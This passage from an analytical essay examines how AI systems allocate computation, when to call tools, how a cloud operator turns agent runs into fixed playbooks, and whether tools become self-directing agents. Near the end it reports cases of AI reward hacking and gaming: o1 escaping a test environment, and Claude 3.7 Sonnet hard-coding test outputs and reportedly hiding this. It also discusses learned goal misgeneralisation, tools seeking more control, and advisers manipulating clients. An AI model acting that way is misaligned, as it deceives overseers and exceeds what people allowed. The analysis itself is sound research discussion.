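These gains largely disappear on new questions, which have no past runs to draw on. They are therefore more useful to a company that runs the same test suite on every new version of its software than to one that answers new customers all day. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026), however, reports that a small trained predictor can estimate the difficulty of unseen prompts, which makes it possible to improve on equal budgets. Bae did not test that predictor, and most of the models in the experiments were small or several years old, so the question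 remains open for current models.

Adapting can also reduce the number of problems solved. In a newer test with Qwen models, taking turns already solved 91% of the problems, and the recommended method solved 4.2 percentage points fewer because it withheld attempts from the few hard problems that remained. Blending its estimates with the overall average removed the loss, though Bae chose the best-performing blend after seeing the results. Adapting also needs a reliable checker, since its gain on the hard tests fell by about 40% when the checker accepted 2% of wrong answers and almost vanished at 5%.

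The clearest evidence that the spread of difficulty matters comes from route planning. Bae (2026), in *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?*, studied three neural networks that propose many routes for each travelling salesman problem and keep the shortest. When all the problems resembled those used in training, sharing a fixed number of proposals unevenly between them reduced the total excess length by at most 2.5%. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar layouts, the reduction was 13.3% for one network, 11.8% for another, and 0.5% for the third, for which the new layouts were hardly any harder. Across the constructed sets of problems, the spread of difficulty predicted the gain, but the average difficulty did not.

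The benefit of reallocation therefore depends on how much difficulty varies for the particular system. A practical method that used 20 proposals per problem to estimate difficulty still achieved about 90% of the possible gain for the first two networks, but it made the routes slightly worse for the third. A standard repair step that removes crossings from a route improved the results about ten times as much as reallocation did, and once it was applied, reallocation added almost no further improvement. The repair step is a fixed procedure that takes about three milliseconds per route.

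### When to call a tool

An agent's budget also includes outside tools such as search engines and calculators. *Position* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that an agent should call a tool only when its own reasoning can't reliably settle the task. In its framework, the Theory of Agent, every model has a "knowledge boundary" between tasks it can complete by itself and tasks that need outside information or action. The agent can't observe this boundary, so it estimates its chance of success without tools and calls one if the estimate is below a threshold.

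Wang and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers. An agent that already knows can answer at once, while another looks up each man and reaches the same answer. They argue that the second approach is inefficient, and that an agent that always delegates tasks it could do itself won't get better at them.

One objection is that a tool can be cheaper than thinking. Let V be the value of a right answer, q the chance that the model's own reasoning finds it, r the cost of that reasoning and t the cost of a tool that always works. Reasoning alone is better only if

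q > 1 − (t − r) ÷ V

With V at 100, a tool that costs 6 and reasoning that costs 1, the model should rely on itself if it is more than 95% sure. Wang and colleagues' rule can handle this case because its threshold can reflect a preference for efficiency. If the tool costs 1 and reasoning costs 6, the threshold becomes 105%, so the model should use the tool even when it is certain it could answer correctly without it. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers may be such a case, since a calculator call is shorter than written-out long multiplication.

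Wang and colleagues could reply that the practice is worth the extra tokens. That depends on whether anyone later trains the model on its own work. If its parameters stay fixed, doing one multiplication the long way won't make later ones easier.

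## Evidence from deployed systems

A system can also save its work without changing the model's parameters, by turning the steps of a successful run into a program. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that does this with faults in a large cloud network and handles tens of thousands of incidents a month. Malik works on networking at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

### Turning agent runs into programs

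The system has a "playbook" for each recurring kind of incident, which can take three forms.

| Form | What the language model does | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-led | Investigates as it sees fit, within set limits | 10,000 to 50,000 |
| Hybrid | Interprets or classifies data at set points in a fixed sequence | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Deterministic | Nothing | 0 |

A new kind of incident always goes to the agent, which can read data freely but waits for a person's approval before changing anything. When the agent fixes a fault, software builds a template from the record of the run by extracting the order of the tool calls, the conditions behind each branch, and the details that will differ next time, such as device names. The agent then uses this template on later incidents of the same kind.

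A template becomes a hybrid playbook after at least ten successful runs, if at least 90% of runs took the same actions in the same order. The runs must include no safety violations or recent human overrides, and the playbook must pass tests the system generates from earlier successes. A hybrid playbook becomes deterministic after at least 50 successes of its own, if the model's classifications are at least 99% consistent and written rules cover every input variation seen so far. A person also reviews the final program.

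With these default settings, the system stops using the model for a fault only after it has fixed that fault at least 60 times. For that to happen within eight months, the fault has to occur about every four days. The agent or a hybrid playbook continues to handle rarer faults, however simple they are.

Ten successes are also weak evidence that a playbook is reliable. A playbook that fails once in 20 runs on average has a 60% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, and an 8% chance of succeeding 50 times. The other tests may catch some bad playbooks, but Malik accepts that the system can promote a pattern too early if it hasn't seen enough cases.

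At launch, the agent led nearly every run. Eight months later, 45% of runs were deterministic, 30% hybrid and 25% agent-led. The cost per incident had fallen by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, which implies the total bill fell by about 40%. Malik also reports that the time to resolve an incident fell from hours to minutes.

The change in the mix of runs could account for the whole saving. At both ends of Malik's token ranges, a hybrid run uses a tenth as many tokens as an agent-led one. The new mix would then use 25% + 30% × 0.1 = 28% of the tokens of a system that always used the agent, a fall of 72%. But the faults left to the agent are the unusual ones, which may take more tokens than average. If so, the mix alone would have saved less, and cheaper models may have contributed the rest. Malik doesn't separate the two effects, and calls the cost figures "platform-level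 observations" rather than a controlled comparison. The figures come from one organisation, where Malik, the only author, works, and no similar network ran without the method.

The agent still leads a quarter of runs, and by the same arithmetic these use nearly 90% of the remaining tokens. Converting every hybrid playbook into a deterministic one would save only another 3% of the original bill. Further large savings would have to come from rare faults, which offer the least repetition to exploit.

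### A firmware update and a harder kind of drift

After a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, one deterministic playbook could no longer read it. The system automatically demoted the playbook to its hybrid form, in which the model could interpret the new format. After a series of clean runs, the system promoted the playbook again.

In the break-even model, a change in conditions makes a procedure worthless, and someone has to pay for a new one. Here the change added a few thousand tokens to each run for a while. With this kind of fallback, a fixed procedure can stay in use when conditions change much faster, because most of it still works after each change.

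However, this change was easy to detect because the program stopped working. The system demotes a playbook if it fails to run, violates a safety rule or fails one of its tests. A change of policy, like the lower signing limit for invoices, might not trigger a demotion, because the old response would still pass tests based on past successes. Someone would have to notice the new policy and change the tests.

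Malik reports that the rate of unnecessary fixes stayed below 5%, with no effect that customers could see, but doesn't give separate rates for the three forms.

OpenAI sells a simpler way to store a procedure. According to the release notes for *ChatGPT Business*, a feature introduced in June 2026 lets a user demonstrate a workflow once and turn it into a skill that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can reuse. OpenAI recommends it for stable, repeatable work. A single demonstration can't show what to do when conditions differ, so the model has to work that out each time it uses the skill.

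### How repetitive real demand is

Malik notes that the method helps less where most incidents are new. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, provides evidence about how much other work repeats. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) matched a sample of Claude traffic to the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation do. The table combines results from that edition and the previous one to show what share of traffic the ten most common tasks made up in chat and in the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software.

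| Month of sample | Chat | API |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% |

API use was narrower than chat in all three samples, and the gap grew from 5 percentage points to 14. Part of the last change may be temporary, since coursework fell from 19% of chats to 12% partly because students in some countries were on holiday. New users also brought more personal questions, and coding moved from chat to the API. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many small API calls that count as different tasks, so the 33% may understate how narrow API use is.

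With 10,000 task types and frequencies proportional to 1/rank, as in the break-even model, the ten most common types would make up 30% of the work. API traffic is slightly more concentrated than that, and chat is much less concentrated. If the labels were a good measure of variety, stored procedures would cover a larger share of the work in business software than in chat.

But the number of labels is a poor measure of how many kinds of task need different handling. Fixing a fault in a program can be one task in such a list, even though each fault may need a different repair. The problem is clearer with broader labels. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations in chat and in Cowork, a product for longer jobs, into more than 30 kinds of output. Explanations, documents and guidance accounted for 43% of the conversations. Three procedures could not handle all of these, because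 an explanation can be about anything.

Combining customers creates an error in the other direction. If ten companies each automate a different task, their combined traffic contains ten kinds of task, though each company has only one. A company deciding whether to write a program needs to know how varied its own work is, which the Economic Index doesn't report. The Index also covers only one provider.

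The reports contain some evidence on drift. Almost every task in the February sample had already appeared in an earlier sample. This doesn't show whether the right way to do each task had changed. For example, the task headings would have stayed the same after the firmware update.

The amount of computing also varies a lot between kinds of work. Among work-related conversations, those about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. Building an app therefore used at least fifteen times as many tokens as an explanation, before counting any variation within each kind.

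### Why companies restrict their agents

If business use is fairly narrow, we would expect companies to often choose fixed sequences of steps. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found that they do, but mostly for reasons other than the price of tokens.

Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed 306 people who build them. Their main survey results come from 86 respondents whose systems were in production or on trial with real users. Respondents could skip questions, so some results rest on far fewer answers.

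Sixteen of the 20 teams used workflows whose steps were put in order in advance. One system for insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to carry out each stage but can't change the overall plan. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automated checks on the results.

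Of the 60 survey respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their system took no more than about ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% said fewer than five. These figures are better evidence of close supervision than of fixed workflows, which is how Pan and colleagues interpret them, because a limit on the number of steps does not fix their order. An agent limited to four steps might choose each one freely, and some of the workflows in the interviews had more than 20 subtasks.

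The teams said that running the models cost very little compared with the time of the experts the models help, such as medical staff and senior engineers, so they used the strongest models they could get. They restricted the agents' choices to make the systems more reliable and easier to control, since most teams had no quick way to check whether an output was correct. Insurance staff, for example, might learn of a mistake only when it delayed a patient's approval or lost money.

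This limits what benchmark token counts can explain. A fixed workflow may be cheaper because experts spend less time finding and correcting its mistakes, even if it saves no tokens. The model with wrong matches includes that time in the loss per error, but Pan and colleagues don't report the size of those losses.

The one team that let its agent explore freely had so much work that commercial models would have been too expensive, so it fine-tuned an open model and ran it on computers the company already owned. Fixing an agent's steps in advance is therefore only one way to make it cheaper, though this team, unlike most, could test its agent's work with automated checks.

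New model releases were another source of drift for some teams. Prompts and workflows that suited one model could break with a newer one, so these teams kept old models running alongside the new ones. Writing the steps in advance doesn't prevent such failures if each step still depends on a model.

The survey can't show how often ordinary software would have been the better choice. Of respondents who had compared their agents with alternatives, 83% preferred the agents, but everyone in this group had already deployed one. Only 39% of those who answered had compared their system with existing software or human work. Many participants came from the researchers' professional networks or from events connected with Berkeley. The answers also reflect the models available in 2025, and better models may since have made some of the restrictions unnecessary.

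### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports newer data, from usage records instead of interviews. It measures how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

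Effort seems to have a heavy tail, since the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 60 times as long as the median. If every turn had the same chance of ending in each second and the median was 45 seconds, the 99.9th percentile would be about seven and a half minutes, or 10 times the median. But time is an imperfect measure of computing, because an agent can run several parts of a job at once.

The longest turns lengthened steadily, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Users gave the agent more autonomy as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched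 from approving each step to watching for mistakes. People who trust agents may also be more likely to keep using them, which would explain some of this pattern.

Supervision adds to the cost of self-direction, and that cost grows with the number of steps if a person approves each one. A person can review a fixed program once and then let it run. On Anthropic's API, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical on long jobs. The agent takes over some of the supervision by deciding when to ask for help. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It is not known how many of those questions were necessary.

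Nearly half of the actions through the API were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Programming is varied work, so this fits the claim that breadth favours agents. But Pan and colleagues also describe coding as a rare case in which quick checks exist, and we can't tell from the usage data whether breadth or quick checks explain coding's large share. That share is also inflated, because the sample counts each action separately and a long coding job involves many actions.

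Not all of these actions come from agents in the sense used here, because the study counts any AI system that can use tools, including a workflow that calls a search engine at a fixed point. Anthropic also couldn't link separate API requests into whole jobs, and it used Claude to classify the requests.

Anthropic's June data allow a better comparison because they cover the same kinds of output in different products. Claude had more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output. Producing a blog post or article took a median of 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork, but only one user instruction in Claude Code. About two-thirds of the overall difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and a gap remained when the model was the same.

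Differences in task breadth therefore can't explain most of this gap. Product design probably matters, and who chooses each product may matter too, since someone who likes to delegate may prefer Claude Code. The study doesn't compare the quality of the results, so it can't show whether one instruction or 13 rounds was the cheaper way to get an equally good article.

### Who chooses the reasoning effort

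Companies that offer chat products also have to decide how long a model should reason about each question. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT as "a single auto-switching system", according to its *Model Release Notes*. A router sent some questions to a fast model and others to one that reasoned longer, though paying users could also choose for themselves.

Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that users reacted badly to GPT-5's router. OpenAI soon added a menu with Auto, Fast and Thinking settings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that most users would want Auto, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. For a time, the router also sent conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

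In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, to reasoning models. A news summary, *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, but had also reduced the number of daily users because people preferred speed to better answers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the decision to cost. Both explanations may be right, since longer reasoning makes users wait and costs the company more.

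The router may have given too little weight to delay, which reduces the value of computation. It may also have picked the wrong questions. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a fixed setting using the same amount of computing, so the decision doesn't show that routing saved nothing. Subscribers on the more expensive plans kept the router.

In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 after it saw that users preferred faster responses, and it reduced the time again in February. It kept a longer setting as an option. OpenAI tunes these settings separately for each model, so the same label can mean different amounts of reasoning on different models.

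In March 2026, OpenAI moved automatic switching to a settings page and introduced a menu offering Instant, Thinking and Pro, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). A later menu listed levels of effort from Instant to Extra High, with Pro above them, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* still listed this range and Pro for GPT-6 in October 2026. TheWinCentral reports that OpenAI dropped a light thinking mode that fewer than 1% of paying subscribers had used. The low use is consistent with the theoretical argument for having only a few settings, although subscribers might not have noticed the mode.

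With such a menu, the user makes part of the decision that the router used to make. People seem to match the model to the work, at least roughly. In Anthropic's March data, paying chat users chose Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. For each extra $10 an hour paid in the occupation that usually does a task, the share using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points in chat and 2.8 points through the API. Developers can write the choice into their software once for each type of task, as in the table of assignments that Lee tested, so they may have more reason to get it right.

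People adjust the reasoning setting much less. In Anthropic's June data, work conversations linked to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those linked to the worst-paid third, but users had turned on extended thinking in 34% of the first group and 31% of the second. Most of the difference in tokens came from longer replies and more rounds of conversation, so users mainly controlled how much computing they used by deciding after each answer whether to ask for more.

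## Will general-purpose AI tools become self-directing?

When a user reads an answer and asks for more, the user directs part of the work and the software directs the rest. Forecasts differ on how much software will direct in the future. Gwern expects systems that choose their own computations and actions to displace pure tools, and *If Anyone Builds It* argues that training on harder problems makes systems more self-directing. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that many bounded services could together do everything a general agent could. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that narrower training might make models less likely to learn to search.

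### Why agents might displace tools

Gwern's economic argument is that human approval limits how much a faster AI can speed up decisions. If approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. As the AI gets faster, approval takes up a larger share of the total time, so there is more to gain from dropping it. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as misclicks.

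This argument supports letting software act without approval, which a fixed program can also do. In Gwern's example of high-frequency trading, software places orders faster than anyone could review them, and it could do so just as well if programmers had written all the trading rules in advance. In the cloud network that Malik describes, the agent needs a person's approval before it changes anything, while deterministic playbooks rely mainly on checks made before they run. Malik bases a playbook's freedom to act on its record, and a more capable model is not by itself a reason to allow more freedom. Pressure to remove people from decisions may therefore favour fixed procedures.

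Gwern's second argument is that making choices makes a system more intelligent. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute and which examples to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a material fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. It needs on the order of 1,000 tests if they are chosen at random, but only about 10 if it picks each one to halve the remaining range.

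In many of Gwern's examples, too, the choices happen during training or design. Once the system has found the temperature, a one-line program can use it. These examples are good evidence that self-direction helps to build tools, but weaker evidence that the finished tools need it. Other examples, such as networks that compute for longer on hard inputs, involve choices during a task, but only about how much to compute.

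Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that agents can't do worse than tools, because an agent can choose not to act, which makes it a tool. Gwern adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time to make up for what it loses by exploring. These conditions matter a lot when comparing costs, because deciding not to act takes computation, and training on a wider range of tasks can make such decisions worse, as it did for SATzilla. Gwern accepts that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing to train, but expects their advantage to grow as tasks become harder and more valuable.

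Developers train models by rewarding results rather than writing their behaviour line by line. If Anyone Builds It claims that a model trained this way becomes more driven as it gets better at hard problems, whether or not anyone wants that. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. Some users reported that Claude hid these shortcuts.

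The examples show that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for. They don't show that harder tasks caused it. Showing that would require comparing similar models trained on easier and harder work. The shortcut in Claude's case was a lookup table, the simplest kind of fixed procedure. The model may have learned that such tables earn rewards, without pursuing any wider aim.

The page also cites METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and argues that longer tasks need more initiative. METR's measurements had been rising exponentially, and by May 2026 METR considered those above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. But longer tasks don't always need more initiative. A program can follow a fixed sequence for days, while a two-minute phone call may need a new decision at every sentence.

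The page's other argument is that companies build agents because customers and investors want them. This is easier to confirm, but customers may just want a system that finishes the job and not care whether it chooses its own steps.

### Dividing the work among services

Drexler starts from the same demand but sees no compelling practical reason to build one general agent that modifies itself and pursues its own goals in the world. He argues that people value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability. Customers will keep wanting new services, but developing those can be another service that AI provides.

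A general-purpose tool has a very broad task distribution because it handles the tasks of all its users. One user wants a translation, another a tax calculation. But a router can send each request to a narrow service, so no service has to handle the full range.

Drexler describes how a router might compare embeddings of tasks and services and pick the service nearest to each task. He cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than 10 million items in milliseconds on one processor, so the search need not take long. Learning embeddings in which nearness predicts success is harder, and the language-model routers tested so far have captured only a small part of the possible gain.

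Drexler compares the services to tiles that cover a space of tasks. If a task falls between tiles, a system that trains new services can fill the gap, but this is slower and the first use is expensive. If that system can't fill the gap, Drexler imagines falling back on an even broader and more expensive one that does AI research and development.

Building a new service for a one-off task makes sense only if it takes less computing than doing the task directly. Otherwise it is more efficient to fall back on an agent, as Malik's network does. Drexler does not object to this, because the services can include agents with bounded tasks. He rejects the idea that general ability has to come from one agent with open-ended goals of its own.

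The more tasks the provider has already seen, the less work reaches the backstop. In the break-even model with 10,000 task types whose frequencies are proportional to 1/rank, the chance that the next task is of a new type falls as follows.

| Tasks seen so far | Chance that the next task is of a new type |
|---|---|
| 100 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

A firm that has handled 1,000 tasks will therefore find about two in five of its next tasks unfamiliar. If a provider learned from 100 such firms with the same mix of work, only one task in 50 would be unfamiliar. Drexler makes a similar point about self-driving cars, which learn from the experience of the whole fleet. A driver who had to help each car through every new situation might give up, but the burden is small if a million cars share each lesson.

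Pooling doesn't help if each firm's tasks are unique to it, or if firms won't share their data. Seeing a task type once also doesn't justify writing a procedure for it. And the router has to detect when a task is new, because the nearest service may be the wrong one.

One of Drexler's premises is out of date. In 2019 AI systems were mostly specialised, and Drexler found it "difficult to imagine" what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. A single language model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions. This makes a general agent easier to build than Drexler expected, but it also makes bounded services easier to build, because a developer can give the same model a different narrow job in each one.

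### Restricting the training tasks

Hubinger and colleagues suggest a similar design for a different reason. If diverse training tasks favour networks that search for plans internally, developers could train many systems on restricted tasks and combine them. Hubinger and colleagues think this might remain competitive with training a single general system.

A router alone doesn't provide the benefit that Hubinger and colleagues describe. If every service uses the same language model, each service handles narrow tasks, but the model was trained on a huge variety of tasks and still has whatever general methods it learned. To get the benefit, developers would have to narrow the training as well as the use.

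Narrow training would probably make the services worse at unfamiliar tasks. In the regression experiments, networks trained on few tasks did well on those tasks but poorly on new ones. Narrow training might prevent learned search, but it would also send more work to the backstop, and someone would still have to provide a system that can handle that work.

Restricting the variety of tasks might not prevent learned search. Hubinger and colleagues list other possible causes, including tasks that involve people. People pursue goals, so a network that predicts what they will do may learn to reason about goals, and could reuse that ability when making its own choices. This could apply to any model trained on human writing, even if the writing covers only one subject.

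Hubinger and colleagues also expect search to be more likely in networks that can save intermediate results, because these networks have more time to compute before they must answer. A language model that writes out its reasoning can refer back to earlier steps. Limiting the length of that reasoning might therefore have some of the same effect as restricting the model's tasks, but nobody has measured how much. These hypotheses date from 2019, and Hubinger and colleagues called the conditions for learned search very poorly understood.

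### When an AI writes the fixed procedure

Turning a task into a program may just make the self-direction happen earlier, because an AI often works out the program's procedure, as Malik's agent does with new faults.

As the range of tasks broadens, less self-direction can move from run time into writing programs. In the break-even model with ten task types, an AI can write ten programs and then take no part in the tasks themselves. With 10,000 types and 10,000 tasks, more than half of the tasks still need decisions at run time.

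The building stage can also follow a fairly fixed procedure. In the method Trooskens and colleagues tested, the model writes functions of 20 to 50 lines inside templates that people have already tested. Software checks each result for security flaws and syntax errors, runs it on trial data and compares the output with reference answers. If a check fails, the model gets the error and tries again. It doesn't choose the sequence of checks or decide which tasks need a program.

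When a decision is made while a program is being built, a person can review it in advance, but a mistake in the program will recur at every use until somebody notices it. Drexler's proposal relies on keeping the system that develops a service separate from the service itself, so that a payroll program, for example, doesn't inherit its builder's freedom to write new programs.

### Routine work and new work

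The breadth of tasks also changes as people use a tool. Some unfamiliar tasks become routine, but as the tool becomes more capable, people give it tasks they hadn't given it before.

Suppose an agent handles all unfamiliar work, and each month 20% of that work becomes routine enough for fixed procedures. Suppose also that total work grows each month, and that all the growth consists of unfamiliar tasks. If g is the monthly growth rate, the agent's share of the work settles at

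g ÷ (g + 20%)

The agent ends up with about 5% of the work at 1% growth, 20% at 5% growth, and half at 20% growth. In each case its share levels off, but the amount of work it does keeps growing with the total. Fixed procedures could therefore handle most tasks while agents still did more work each year.

The first process outpaced the second in Malik's network, where the agent ended up leading roughly half as many runs as before even though incidents doubled. But a cloud network is a favourable case, because the added incidents can be largely familiar faults on more equipment. By contrast, users can bring any kind of task to a general-purpose assistant.

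### Reliability, audit and delay

Even an agent that costs no more than a program may be less suitable. Trooskens and colleagues cite research in which language models gave different outputs on repeated runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, with accuracy varying by up to 15%. This is a problem in health insurance, one of their intended uses, because an insurer may have to explain why it refused a claim. With a compiled program, an auditor can trace the refusal to a line of code.

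Programs are also less exposed to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions to a model in a document or web page. A program that runs without a model can't follow such instructions. One that calls a model only to read a date from a form can limit the damage by rejecting any output that isn't a date.

Malik estimates that about 50% of agent-led behaviour is reproducible, compared with 90% for hybrid playbooks and 100% for deterministic ones, but doesn't explain where these figures come from. Malik rates all three forms equally auditable because the system records every run in full. This is a lower standard of auditability than Trooskens and colleagues set, because a record of past runs doesn't show what an agent will do next, as a program's code does.

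Deterministic playbooks finish in milliseconds, while agent-led runs take seconds to minutes. When a network fault cuts off customers, the time a playbook saves may matter far more than the savings in tokens.

A fixed procedure can still be wrong. A program with the wrong refund rule gives the wrong refund every time, even if it logs every step. Gwern also points out that data from routine use contain few of the worst situations, because experts avoid them, so a system trained on such data can fail badly when one occurs. A playbook extracted from successful runs has the same weakness. The reliability advantages of fixed procedures apply to cases that somebody has seen and tested, which is another reason to give unfamiliar cases to agents, with closer supervision.

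### What cheaper inference changes

If all token prices fall in proportion, a break-even count based only on tokens stays the same. But human work and waiting time don't become cheaper along with tokens. Including them gives

break-even count = (human work + tokens to build × price) ÷ (tokens saved per use × price + value of time saved per use)

Suppose a program takes 10,000 tokens to build and saves 500 tokens per use. The table shows what changes when building it also requires $60 of an engineer's time for review, and then when each use also saves five cents' worth of waiting.

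| Price per million tokens | Tokens only | With $60 of human work | With human work and time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20 uses | 6,020 uses | about 1,000 uses |
| $2 | 20 uses | 60,020 uses | about 1,200 uses |

If a program's only benefit is using fewer tokens, a tenfold price cut means it needs about ten times as many uses to recover the cost of its review, so cheaper inference favours deciding at run time. If its main benefit is speed, the price cut changes little. The number of uses needed also depends on how many tokens each use saves. A program that replaced a 100,000-token agent run would recover the cost of the same review after about 30 uses at the higher price and 300 at the lower one. If cheaper models could do the engineer's review reliably, review would cost less too, which would favour programs again.

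The prices of reading and writing tokens don't always fall in proportion. At Opus 4.5's launch prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, an agent run that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 2,000 costs 55 cents. Writing a 10,000-token program costs 25 cents, ignoring what the model reads. If only the price of reading halved, the agent run would cost 30 cents and the program would still cost 25.

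Cheaper inference weakens the case for one kind of self-direction, in which the tool decides how much computing each task gets. In the earlier example, where 40% of tasks benefited from extra computing, checking first beat both fixed rules by 1.4 per task. If the extra computing and the check both become three-quarters cheaper, giving every task extra computing gains 3 per task and checking first gains 3.35, so the advantage of checking shrinks to 0.35. Once computing is cheap enough, giving every task plenty of it is the simpler choice.

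Lower prices also widen the range of tasks worth giving to an agent. Nobody would pay a dollar for an agent run that produces 50 cents of value, but many people might pay ten cents. Some of the added tasks will be small and rare, and these are the least worth writing a program for.

### From choosing computations to choosing goals

A system that chooses its own computations, tools and steps may still work only on tasks that people assign it. Some writers think that choosing how to do a task leads to choosing which tasks to do.

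*Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks an AI tool for the best plan to achieve almost any goal with the resources available, that plan would include turning the tool into an agent that pursues the goal. The tool is itself one of those resources, and may be the most capable one its owner has. Gwern adds that a capable tool contains its own planning processes, and that one of these might discover dangerous intermediate aims, and act on them, while working out how to plan.

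Whether a general-purpose AI tool becomes self-directing depends on what it can propose. Google Maps only proposes routes, and following one doesn't give the program control of the car. A language model can propose that the user give it more control, for example by letting it access a mailbox and send the replies. The user may well agree, and the tool then becomes an agent that chooses its own steps toward the goal the user chose.

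A network could also acquire a goal by learning to search. To search, it needs some way to score the options, and programmers don't set that objective directly. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and either would work perfectly in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a system that had learned to look for red things would competently go to the wrong place. In this sense, a system could have a goal that no person gave it and that it never decided to adopt.

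The chess experiments support only part of this account, because they found look-ahead inside a network but not an objective other than winning. The network tends to reject winning sacrifices for safer moves, which is a little like preferring red things to doors, but an ordinary rule of thumb could produce the same behavior.

The case against the step from choosing computations to choosing goals is that plenty of software does only the first. Neither a restart schedule nor SATzilla, for example, can replace the formula it is given with a different problem. A computation's value depends on how much it improves a decision by some standard, which the designer supplies. A system could become extremely good at choosing computations while working only on timetables.

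Drexler argues that planning systems can also avoid the incentive to take over. An adviser rewarded for good results has a reason to manipulate the client into following its advice. Rewarding it instead for accurately predicting what would happen under each option removes that reason. Drexler accepts that competition could still favour advice that people like to hear. The design also depends on training giving the adviser the intended objective, and the example of the red doors is a reason to doubt that it will.

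Drexler thinks competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. A firm that wants its invoices paid gains nothing from a system that might pursue other goals. But Gwern's list of what people want includes, instead of good stock tips, "a money pump spitting cash at us". An agent told to make money has to decide which customers to pursue, what to sell them and when to give up, even though a person set the overall aim, whereas an agent told to fix one bug has few goals to choose. If people keep giving general-purpose tools broader assignments, the tools could therefore come to choose most of their working goals without any change in how they are built.
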